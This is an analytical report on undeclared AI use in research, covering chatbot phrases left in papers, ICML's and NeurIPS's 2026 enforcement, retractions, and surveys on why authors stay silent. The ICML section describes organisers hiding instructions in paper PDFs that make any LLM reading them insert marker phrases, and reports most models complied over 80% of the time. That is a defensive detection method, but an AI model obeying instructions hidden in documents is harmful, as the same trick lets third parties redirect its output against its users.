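Some authors paste in a chatbot's reply without reading it closely. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, added examples from the website Retraction Watch, and checked each result by hand. The first 500 cases were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Of these, 49% mentioned the limits of a model's training data, for example by referring to its last knowledge update. Another 58 contained the words "Regenerate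 response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT.

About a fifth of the 500 articles came from major publishers, nearly all of which had a general policy requiring authors to declare AI use. Journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 (3%). They formally corrected five articles without retracting them, and only one of those five ended up complying with the journal's declaration policy.

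Such a phrase is much stronger evidence of AI use in a single paper than a detector's score is. One article's introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", which leaves little doubt that a chatbot drafted it. But these phrases don't always mean that a chatbot drafted the text. In another case, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some new passages and had forgotten to delete the button label.

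Glynn's collection can't be used to estimate the rate of undeclared use, because it includes only papers that contain phrases such as "regenerate response". A quick proofread would remove these phrases, so the 500 cases represent the most careless authors. Such papers can also contain worse errors. In a *PLOS ONE* article, "regenerate response" was left in the reference list, and the editors then found that 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. An author who deleted the phrase might still have left the false references in.

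### Whether the gap is mostly language editing

Much of the undeclared use could be editing that authors reasonably believed they didn't have to declare. Springer's policy used to exempt AI copy editing. AACR (2025) tells people submitting meeting abstracts to declare AI that produces "new text or other material", and an author who asked a chatbot to correct grammar might well conclude that the rule didn't apply. The comparison above covers journal manuscripts rather than abstracts, but authors could have taken the same view of both. The pattern by country also fits this explanation. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from mostly non-English-speaking countries involved an LLM, compared with 37% from English-speaking ones.

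Exempt editing could explain the whole gap at the AACR journals only if at least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts involved no other AI use. That is possible, since most declarations in medical journals are about language, but excluding language editing would also reduce the number of declarations. If 68% of the declarations involved only editing, which is about the share at the JAMA Network, and the same were true of the flagged manuscripts, 827 flagged manuscripts and 207 declarations would remain. The maximum reporting rate would still be 25%.

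The objection therefore holds only if editing makes up a larger share of undeclared use than of declared use. Some authors probably leave out editing because they think it is exempt, which would support the objection, while others probably leave out that a chatbot drafted their paper because they are embarrassed, which would undermine it. No text-based method can show which is more common.

In passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. This suggests that authors use AI for more than correcting English, since an author who struggles with English needs help with both sections. The difference could still come partly from the detection method, because methods sections leave less room for marker words, and an LLM might edit one without adding any.

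Some critics would remove the exemption. Gray wants authors to declare any use of an LLM that affected the final text. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn argued that "light editing" has no clear boundary. He and Bu had described authors who don't declare as cautious, but Glynn rejected this, saying "I would describe it as a lie." "Lie" is too harsh for an author whose journal exempted copy editing, but Glynn is right about the boundary. Vicario's article showed that polished text can score almost the same as text that AI drafted. Under a rule that exempts editing, an author whose paper is flagged can always reply that AI only improved the English, and the editors would need drafts or other records to check.

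## Promises about AI use that were checked: ICML and NeurIPS in 2026

The comparisons so far can't distinguish authors who knowingly broke a disclosure rule from those who misunderstood it or never read it. Two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, came closer to doing so in 2026. Each set a specific limit on AI use, had people confirm in writing that they had kept to it, and then checked for breaches.

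### Reviewers who promised to use no AI

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025 and offered two rules in 2026. The stricter rule prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The looser rule let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) expected the stricter rule to cause less conflict than the bans at earlier conferences, because most reviewers under it would have agreed to it.

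Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that of the 16,824 reviewers who gave a preference, about 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the looser rule, and 50% accepted either. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the looser rule, although 486 reviewers recruited late had no choice. About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, were placed under the ban and wrote about 53,000 reviews. They had to affirm on the review form that they had strictly followed their assigned rule, and the form carried a warning that any breach could lead to desk rejection of their own papers (rejection without full peer review).

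To check these promises, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any LLM that read it to include two phrases in its output. They had drawn the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. Software then searched the reviews for both phrases, and a person checked every match. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews written under the ban was one in 10,000.

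ICML found the markers in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, which is 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban and about 4.6% of the reviewers. Only 51 reviewers had markers in more than half of their reviews, so the other 455 had either used AI for only some reviews or copied its output only some of the time. ICML removed the 51 from the reviewer pool. It also rejected the 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers under its reciprocal reviewing scheme, which makes authors review in return for submitting. The other 108 had no papers under that scheme. Some of the reviewers ICML caught wrote to the organisers to admit the breach.

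### Why the count is a minimum

A marker appears only if a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and included its output in the review. A reviewer who asked an LLM to explain a proof but wrote the review alone would have broken the rule without leaving either phrase. The LLMs also didn't always follow the hidden instructions, though most models did so more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline.

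The markers missed much of the LLM use by reviewers under the looser rule. Of those who answered a later survey, 91.5% had used an LLM, but the markers flagged only about 2.9% of this group's reviews. Much of that use was permitted polishing and background reading, which the markers were not designed to catch.

In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey in July 2026, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM anyway. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. Including them raises the share to about 26%, which would mean that the markers detected fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule. That estimate is rough because only about 7% of reviewers responded and the most highly rated reviewers were overrepresented, though adjusting for the ratings raised the 22.5% only to 23.3%.

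Kim and colleagues also used the detector Pangram to compare reviews written under the two rules. ICML had randomly assigned 1,920 of the reviewers who were willing to accept either rule to one or the other, and Kim and colleagues scored 500 reviews from each group.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
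| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written (randomised reviewers) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

All three measures indicate that the ban reduced AI use, but by different amounts. The survey suggests that the ban cut AI use by three-quarters, though people who disliked AI had often chosen the ban and would have used it less anyway. The detector comparison avoids that problem and shows a reduction of only a fifth. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classified 41% of reviews as wholly or partly AI-generated.

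Under the looser rule, more people reported AI use than the detector found, as expected, because asking an LLM about a paper leaves no trace in the review. Under the ban, far fewer people reported AI use than the detector found. Some reviewers may have hidden a breach even in an anonymous survey, or the 7% who responded may have been more careful than the rest. The detector may also have flagged some reviews because of grammar checkers that rewrite sentences, which the ban arguably allowed. The true rate of breaches is therefore uncertain, but the survey and the detector both give estimates many times higher than the markers do.

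Reviewers still broke the rules after a more permissive policy replaced a ban. Of those surveyed under the looser policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, such as having an LLM identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

### The NeurIPS position papers

A position paper argues for a view about what a field should do, instead of reporting new technical results. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS required that humans write the text, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors could use AI more freely in the underlying research. When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI, if at all, and attest that they had followed the rule.

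The organisers then ran Pangram on the submissions. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, meaning that Pangram classified every passage as AI-generated, compared with 8.2% of the previous year's position papers. As a control, they also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, held before ChatGPT was released, and none reached 50%.

Pangram usually analyses passages of 250 to 350 words, so a few AI-written sentences might cause it to flag a whole passage. The organisers therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They based their decisions on this more cautious analysis, combined with other evidence.

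| Detector score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

In all, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) with no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123, authors had until June 15 to show, from version histories, that AI had not supplied the substance of the paper. NeurIPS repeated both totals in its June 2026 newsletter but did not report how many authors had sent evidence or how many of the 123 papers had avoided rejection. It does not appear to have published the outcome since.

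The 22 papers allow an estimate of how often authors declared AI use. About 600 papers scored 50% or more on the 100-word analysis, and the organisers acted against 301 of them. If the organisers applied their rule consistently, the remaining 300 or so must all have included a declaration of some AI use, because NeurIPS would otherwise have rejected them too. So among papers that scored at least 50% but fell outside the stricter conditions, more than nine in ten included a declaration, a far higher rate than at any of the medical journals.

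However, all these authors had also attested that AI did no more than peripheral editing, and Pangram had classified at least half of their text as AI-generated. They may have told the truth about whether they used AI but understated how much. They may also have been accurate about both, because text that AI has only polished can score very highly, as the research-integrity director's article did when *Nature* tested it.

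### How far the detector can be trusted

To test Pangram, the organisers had GPT-5.5 alter ten passages from human-written papers, with changes ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly prohibited changes and none of the permitted ones. When AI completed a partly human passage, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% of the text or less. The organisers also had ChatGPT write ten complete position papers. On the 100-word analysis, all ten scored at least 70% and seven scored at least 90%.

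Ten samples are too few to rule out a sizeable error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged a fifth of lightly edited passages, a test on ten of them would still produce no errors about 11% of the time. Scattered errors wouldn't matter much, because a paper was at risk only if at least half of its passages were flagged. Errors matter most when an author used the same permitted editing throughout, because the whole paper could then be flagged.

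Larger tests suggest that the detector rarely flags text that humans wrote without help. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%). However, Pangram classified between 26.5% and 45.2% of LLM-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field, and this share also varied strongly with the LLM version. NeurIPS is therefore unlikely to have accused more than one or two authors who used no AI at all, but it probably missed many who broke the rule.

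The harder cases lie between those two groups. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The detectors often classified human-written reviews that an LLM had only polished as AI-written. Such polishing is close to what NeurIPS allowed. The NeurIPS organisers acknowledged that authors who use AI responsibly often can't be told apart from those who don't, and they put the burden of proof on the authors.

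BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, a commentary prompted by a rejected author's complaint on Reddit, calls the use of declarations circular. A high detector score makes a denial look false, and the apparent falsehood then becomes a reason to reject the paper. The criticism applies to the 22 papers, where the score was the only evidence against the denial. It is weaker for the other 156 rejections, which did not depend on the authors' declarations.

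The rule for the 22 papers also set a stricter threshold for honest authors who used no AI than for those who used it and said so. The first group risked rejection at a score of 50%, while the second was safe up to 80%. Few honest authors can have been harmed, since none of the 159 older papers reached 50%.

### ICLR's penalty for undeclared use

In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without declaring it. It planned to use detectors only to decide which papers its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, should examine. It would act only if they found concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist.

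ICLR later reported 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions, but this total covers every kind of procedural and content violation, and the conference did not publish a separate count for undeclared AI use. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that 9% of the submissions, or about 1,750, were more than half AI text. If 36% of these had no statement about AI, the same share as among all submissions, about 630 papers would have used AI extensively without declaring it. The published total does not show whether ICLR rejected most of them or almost none.

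The evidence required makes a low number more likely. Invented references show carelessness whether or not the authors declared their use of AI. ICLR rejected every paper in which it confirmed such references, so a paper could be rejected even if its authors had declared AI use.

Reviewers at ICLR also had to declare their AI use. The same outside analysis classified 21% of reviews, which would be about 16,000, as fully AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged, so they could consider this when judging quality. It announced that reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would be removed from the pool, but it reported no penalties for failing to declare AI use.

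### Retraction for undeclared use

Journals can also penalise undeclared AI use after publication. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the guidelines now recommend retraction for any form of misrepresentation, and list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" alongside fraud and identity theft. They are advisory, and a journal needs clear evidence before it retracts. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, corrections are for small errors that don't affect the conclusions and involve no misconduct. If an otherwise sound paper lacks a declaration because of an oversight, an editor could therefore reasonably retract or correct it.

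Some journals had begun retracting papers for this reason before the guidelines changed. *Neurosurgical Review*, a Springer Nature journal, had retracted 129 articles in 2025 by February 10 (Retraction Watch, *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university's retractions rise drastically*, 2025). It had received so many apparently AI-written commentaries and letters that it stopped accepting them. Researchers at Saveetha University in India wrote 87 of the retracted commentaries, including 35 by two of its dental researchers. According to the notices, the articles arrived within a short period and show strong signs of LLM text "without proper disclosure by the authors".

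One of the two researchers, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, told Retraction Watch that retraction was meant for serious misconduct such as fabricated data, and that a missing declaration was a procedural oversight. That would be a good argument about one paper, but it is weaker for dozens of commentaries from two people, because at that volume it is doubtful that they checked what they submitted. The notices contain no accusations of false findings, though. Undeclared AI use was probably the easiest breach to prove.

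The journal has continued to issue such retractions since the COPE revision. A *Retraction Note* (2026), published in March, withdrew a 2024 systematic review of robotic treatment for brain aneurysms by Łajczak, Jurek and colleagues, who disagree with the retraction. Its wording is almost the same as that of the earlier notices. It doesn't specify which passages looked AI-generated or how the publisher determined this, so readers can't judge whether the AI use went beyond the copy editing that the journal's rules exempted.

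These retractions seem to be exceptions. By late 2024, journals had corrected very few of the papers Glynn had collected as suspected cases of undeclared AI use.

### Whether the penalties discourage honest declarations

A rule can discourage declarations if admitting a breach costs as much as being caught. Let L be the loss from a breach that someone admits, F the extra penalty for hiding one, and p the chance that the organisers discover it. A person who admits the breach loses L for certain. A person who hides it loses p·(L + F) on average. Admitting it is therefore the better choice only if

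F > L·(1 − p) / p.

At ICML, the chance of catching a breach (p) was about 18%, based on an estimate from the survey of how many people had broken the rule. To make admitting a breach the better choice, the extra penalty for hiding it would have had to be about four and a half times the penalty for admitting it. A conference that already rejects people's papers for a first breach has little room to add that much.

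The formula applies only to people who have broken the rule and care only about the penalty. Most surveyed reviewers under the ban said they followed it, and many of them probably value keeping a promise for its own sake. But people who follow the rule have nothing to admit, so the incentive affects exactly the people whose declarations would be informative.

The declaration on ICML's review form had only one box, "Affirmed", and ticking it was mandatory. A reviewer who had used an LLM in breach of the ban had to tick it falsely, withhold the review or write to the organisers. Kim and colleagues recommend a form on which reviewers can describe what they used an LLM for, without stigma. Some of the people they surveyed wanted no restrictions of this kind, arguing that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others preferred a total ban because they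 thought any permitted use would gradually expand.

*Neurosurgical Review* gave authors the clearest reason to declare. Its rules allowed documented LLM use, so a declaration would have removed the stated ground for retraction. At NeurIPS the incentive was mixed. NeurIPS rejected papers that scored above 90% regardless of what their authors had declared. Between 50% and 80%, a declaration protected the paper only if it described permitted use, since admitting that AI had drafted the text meant admitting a rule violation. Next year's authors can learn from this that declaring some copy-editing is safer than declaring nothing. That would raise the declaration rate, but authors who only corrected their grammar and authors who had AI write the paper would have the same reason to make the same declaration.

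## Why people do not declare: surveys and experiments

Most authors who do not declare their AI use never made a promise like the one ICML's reviewers made. Some may not know what they have to declare, or may not notice the AI in their software. Others may expect a declaration to count against them. Researchers have surveyed people about these reasons and run experiments on how readers react to declarations, but they have rarely observed people deciding whether to declare.

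### Unclear rules

Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports the largest recent survey, which covers more than 2,600 researchers around the world. Support for disclosure was strong, but 74% were unclear about which AI use they should disclose. One respondent tried to make their AI use undetectable because they weren't sure what to disclose.

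The 74% figure probably overstates how many people were personally confused. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) describes it as the share who felt there was a "general lack of clarity". A researcher could agree with that and still know what their own journal requires.

Journals often had not asked authors about AI use, or authors did not remember being asked. Of 1,119 respondents who had published an article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40% said it had not, and 18% were unsure. Among those who had published a book, 52% said nobody had asked, as did 61% of grant applicants. He and Bu found that about 70% of leading journals required a declaration, so some of these authors were probably subject to a rule nobody had told them about.

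Even when a journal asks for declarations, researchers disagree about which uses of AI need declaring. Chemaya and Martin (2024), in *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, surveyed 271 academics, mostly economists, in August and September 2023. Only 22% thought authors should report using ChatGPT to fix grammar, while opinion on using it to rewrite text was almost evenly split, with 52% saying authors should report it. Similarly, Mohapatra and Pruthi's computer scientists rated the average task as needing a declaration "sometimes".

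Respondents' ethical views were the best predictor of these opinions. Those who thought that rewriting with ChatGPT was or might be unethical were 56 percentage points more likely to want it reported than those who saw no ethical problem, after adjusting for academic rank and native language. People presumably do less of what they think is unethical, so researchers who rewrite their papers with ChatGPT are probably less likely than other researchers to see a need to report it.

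Chemaya and Martin also tested whether a detector could enforce a distinction between correcting grammar and rewriting. They had GPT-3.5 correct the grammar of 2,716 published abstracts and, separately, rewrite them. For 24% of the abstracts, the detector gave the grammar-corrected version a higher AI score than the rewritten one.

Editors also disagree about how much AI use requires a declaration. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) interviewed 18 journal editors, 14 of them in health professions education. All thought authors should declare substantial AI use, but they defined "substantial" differently. Some wanted full transparency, including the prompts, while others wanted more detail only when AI had a larger effect on the content. Nearly half didn't know how authors were asked about AI in their own journal's submission system. One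 editor had noticed that declarations were becoming shorter, and that authors now often wrote only that AI had improved the grammar or flow.

Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) found similar disagreement among digital humanities scholars, who considered disclosure important but seldom practised it. Most of them wanted institutions to set the rules instead of leaving the decision to individuals.

### Readers want declarations more than writers do

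A writer also has a personal stake in where the threshold for disclosure lies. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, analysed the answers of 727 adults in the United States who had each read a short description of someone writing with AI. Participants took the point of view of either the reader or the writer and said yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions also varied in whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort they made, whether they steered the AI towards a definite goal, and how much of its text they copied.

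Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. For example, if 80% of readers thought a text needed a declaration, about 45% of writers would agree.

The 79.7% figure applies only to descriptions where all four of those features were low. Averaged over every combination, writers' odds were about 52% lower than readers' under the same statistical model. Nearly all of the gap comes from cases where the writer let the AI take the lead; when the writer steered it, readers and writers gave almost the same answers. Writers saw the least need for a declaration in the cases where readers wanted one most. If authors behave the same way, declarations will leave out a disproportionate share of the uses that readers care about.

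These participants were members of the public judging imaginary cover letters, tutorials and blog posts, so the numbers may not carry over to researchers. But Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the responsible use of AI, described an early-career researcher with similar reasoning in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The researcher did not report AI use if he could have done the task himself. Among Fang and colleagues' participants, the odds of wanting a declaration fell by about half when the writer could have produced the text without AI.

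### AI that people do not notice

Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for the result, or that AI has become so common in writing software that they no longer notice it. Staiman likewise reports that many universities he trains have Microsoft's Copilot assistant built into their search, e-mail and word processing software, so researchers can use AI without being fully aware of it.

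People seem to judge whether authors should report a tool by how familiar it is as well as by what it does. In Chemaya and Martin's survey, 22% of respondents thought authors should report using ChatGPT to fix grammar, compared with 14% for Grammarly and 5% for Microsoft Word. Grammarly already used AI models at the time. No experiment has isolated the effect of familiarity.

People may fail to declare AI use because they forget it, as well as because they don't notice it. Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept records of their AI use as they worked. The rest would have to remember months of small requests when they filled in the journal's declaration form.

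This explanation works best for minor uses. A researcher may not notice that a word processor has suggested the end of a sentence, but will notice pasting a whole draft into a chatbot. The explanation therefore can't account for much of the undeclared use at the cancer-research journals, where a detector flagged over a third of manuscripts.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

In the Oxford University Press survey, 44% of researchers worried that disclosing AI use would harm how others saw their work. Staiman lists this fear first among the reasons researchers give for not disclosing, because a single editor or reviewer who dislikes AI can get a paper rejected. Staiman, who owns a company that edits and translates papers, also reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts. This is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that some authors pay to hide their AI use.

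In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured how many people intended to hide their LLM use. On average across five tasks in which secrecy was common, 72% intended not to mention it and 54% intended to actively conceal it, compared with 40% and 16% for a general information search. Participants also expected other people to judge them more harshly than they judged themselves.

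They were probably right to expect some penalty. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell in every experiment when someone disclosed AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples:

| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
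|---|---|---|
| Professor who used AI for grading | Students | 16% |
| Firm that used AI in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| Graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust also fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Elsevier's model declaration includes an assurance of human review, so it may not do much to protect authors from this loss of trust. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate when AI has done some of it. Participants who liked technology also lost trust, but slightly less.

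In 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, people also rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it.

The amount of detail in a declaration may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, trust fell when a detailed statement explained how AI had contributed, but not when the statement was one line long. Yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version. Authors who expect the same reaction would have a reason to keep their declarations short, which may help explain the vague declarations in medical education journals.

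The evidence of a penalty for declaring AI use in research writing is weaker. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries with blog posts about research, participants did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew its source. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a randomised trial built around a hypothetical conference, reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether an abstract came from AI. The trial also varied whether the people editing the abstracts knew the source, so it is better evidence that AI text can pass review than that declaring AI use is harmless.

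Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, separated the effect of AI on the text from the effect of believing that AI was involved. They showed 69 people with a background in machine learning or statistics three versions of each abstract: the human original, the original edited by an LLM, and one written entirely by an LLM. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, telling one who had written each version and asking the other to guess, which it couldn't do reliably. Overall, participants rated the edited abstracts best and the fully generated ones worst, but they also preferred abstracts they believed a human had written.

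These results give authors a reason not to declare AI editing, because those who say nothing get the better text without the suspicion. The study was small, though, and 16 of its 69 participants were colleagues of the researchers. It also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the low ratings for fully generated abstracts may not apply to current systems.

There is little direct evidence on how editors react to declarations. JAMA Network editors rejected manuscripts with a declaration more often, but those manuscripts may have been weaker for other reasons. All the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed stressed that their journals did not punish disclosure. But one had seen colleagues single out a paper for discussion because its authors had used AI, and admitted that "we're talking out of both sides of our mouth".

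### The reasons people give

Linardon, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, asked researchers directly why they had not declared. Of 158 eating-disorder researchers who answered an anonymous survey in June 2025, 110 had used generative AI in their research. Thirty-five of the 110 had disclosed it and 75 had not. Those 75 could choose more than one reason:

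| Reason for not disclosing | Number | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The use was too minor to be worth disclosing | 45 | 60% |
| Did not think it was necessary | 42 | 56% |
| Unsure how or where to disclose | 14 | 19% |
| The journal, conference or funder did not require it | 13 | 17% |
| Concern about how others would see it | 12 | 16% |
| Did not consider it until after publication | 2 | 3% |

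Taken at face value, this result means that the threshold matters far more than fear. It also resembles the answers of the orthopaedic surgeons with undeclared payments, who most often said that the payment was unrelated to their presentation.

Even in an anonymous survey, "too minor" is a more comfortable answer than "afraid", and people can sincerely believe it because it is convenient. The 16% is therefore probably a minimum for fear. It also measures something different from the 44% in the Oxford University Press survey, which included worried researchers who might have declared anyway. Similarly, the 19% who were unsure how to disclose differs from the 74% who found the rules unclear, because someone can find the rules unclear without that being what stopped them from declaring.

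Surveys probably also understate how much AI use goes undeclared. Linardon and colleagues asked whether people had ever disclosed their use, so someone who used AI on ten papers and declared it on one would count among the 35. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of the journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the extent of their use. By comparison, at least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts at the cancer-research journals included no declaration of AI use.

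People who don't notice the AI in their tools can't report it in a survey either, and people who have broken a rule may not trust a promise of anonymity. At ICML, far fewer reviewers admitted breaking the ban than a detector's results suggested. Who chooses to respond could also bias the results in either direction, because heavy users may be more interested in a survey about AI and people with something to hide may be less willing to answer it.

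### The decision as an inequality

Once someone knows that they have AI use to declare, the decision depends on what they expect to happen. Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, did not run an experiment, but gathered the factors that earlier studies had identified. Their social factors include the chance that readers will detect the AI, the penalty for hiding it, and the harm and benefit of disclosing it. Those four fit into one condition. Let p be the chance of being caught, S the total loss if caught, B the benefit of openness and C the cost of admitting AI use. A person who weighs only these things will declare if

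p·S + B > C.

The condition for admitting a breach at ICML is a special case of this. Being open brings no benefit, and the loss from being caught includes what the person would have lost by admitting the breach.

Suppose, for illustration, that admitting AI use lowers an author's reputation by 10 points, being open about it adds back 2, and being caught hiding it lowers reputation by 40. Declaring is then better for the author's reputation only if the chance of being caught is above 20%.

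| Assumed situation | p | p·S + B | C | Declare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal that seldom checks | 3% | 3.2 | 10 | No |
| Conference with hidden markers | 18% | 9.2 | 10 | No, but nearly |
| Journal that seldom checks, in a field where admitting AI use costs little | 3% | 3.2 | 3 | Yes |

One probability is loosely based on the share of papers that journals corrected or retracted among those Glynn found with chatbot phrases. The other is loosely based on the estimated share of rule-breaking reviewers that ICML's markers caught. An ordinary author, who deletes such phrases, would face a risk much lower than 3%.

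The experiments support the assumption that S is larger than C, but they don't show that it is four times as large. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, an AI label reduced the credibility of a public health message but not of the institution behind it. The institution lost trust if people learned of the AI use later. Participants who weren't told about the AI use didn't suspect it, which suggests that p is small for competent work.

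When p is close to zero, the size of the sanction hardly matters and the condition becomes B > C, meaning that people will declare if they gain more than they lose by being open. There are some signs of a benefit. One editor in Lingard and colleagues' study found a detailed, point-by-point declaration "refreshing", and editors generally said that detail built trust, though some admitted it could also invite scrutiny.

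The inequality leaves out people who declare because they think it is right. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, valuing transparency and honesty was strongly associated with thinking a declaration was necessary. The inequality also leaves out how often others declare. Fang and Lee list this as a separate factor, since writers may take their colleagues' silence as a sign that no declaration is necessary.

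### A conference where AI involvement was a credential

At most journals, authors have a reason not to declare AI use, because it makes them look worse. The incentive was reversed at Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers held in October 2025. AI systems had to be the main authors of the papers and also reviewed them. Submitters filled in a checklist that rated AI's share of the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing.

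An author there gained nothing by hiding AI use, because a paper that humans had mostly written did not qualify. The temptation was to exaggerate. If G is the gain from claiming more AI involvement than there was, q the chance that somebody discovers the human's part, and S again the loss if they do, exaggerating pays when

G > q·S.

Exaggerated AI use is probably even harder to discover than hidden AI use. Detectors can suggest that AI wrote a paragraph, but they can't show that a person chose the hypothesis or quietly fixed the code. Only complete logs of the work could show that, and the person with a motive to exaggerate would usually be the one keeping them. Some researchers may also have understated AI's part because they wanted credit for their own ideas.

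The conference selected for papers with heavy AI involvement, so high ratings on the checklist would be expected whether or not people exaggerated. At ICLR, the declaration rate gave a minimum for actual AI use, because few people had a reason to declare AI they hadn't used. But at a venue that rewards AI involvement, declared use could be well above actual use.

### What each remedy would change

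To declare AI use, an author has to notice it, think the rule covers it, and be willing to admit it. If these three conditions are independent, the reporting rate is the product of their probabilities. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that authors notice 90% of their AI use, think the rule covers 40% of what they notice, and are willing to admit half of that. The reporting rate is then 18%. Rules clear enough to raise the 40% to 90% would increase the rate to about 41%, removing all fear of admitting AI use would increase it to 36%, and making authors notice all their use would increase it to only 20%.

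In practice these three reasons are not independent, because an author who fears the consequences has an incentive to decide that their use was minor. Clearer rules would also help here by making that decision harder to justify. Examples of what does and doesn't count would address the confusion that Lingard and colleagues found, and a question that names common tools, including those built into word processors, would help people who don't notice they are using them. Neither measure would change the behaviour of an author who understands the rule and prefers not to comply.

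Penalties address only that last group, and only if authors think someone will catch them. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply with a mandatory policy if organisations enforce it strictly, for example with AI detectors. Staiman opposes that, partly because detectors are unreliable and reinforce the idea that AI help with writing is forbidden. In the inequality, enforcement raises p but may also raise C. Penalties could also lead honest but confused authors to declare every spelling check, which would make declarations less informative.

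Making AI use seem normal lowers C, and Schilke and Reimann think it could soften the loss of trust. Mathematics may be an example, since many of the preprints that De Bie checked openly declared AI use for the mathematics itself. Even there, some authors who declared AI use refused to name the model. Normalising AI use would also make exposure less damaging. If S in the earlier illustration fell from 40 to 12 while C fell to 3, the left-hand side would be about 2.4, which is below C, and the author would stay silent after all.

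Normalisation also leads people to stop thinking of a familiar tool as something to declare. Only 5% of Chemaya and Martin's respondents thought they should report using Word to correct their grammar, though few authors would be embarrassed to admit it.

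## Courts, software projects and workplaces

Courts began asking about AI because chatbots invent legal cases and a lawyer who cites one misleads the judge, a narrower concern than that of journals. Judges and opponents can look up the cases a filing cites, so undeclared AI use in court sometimes comes to light without AI-detection software.

### From declaring AI use to certifying checks

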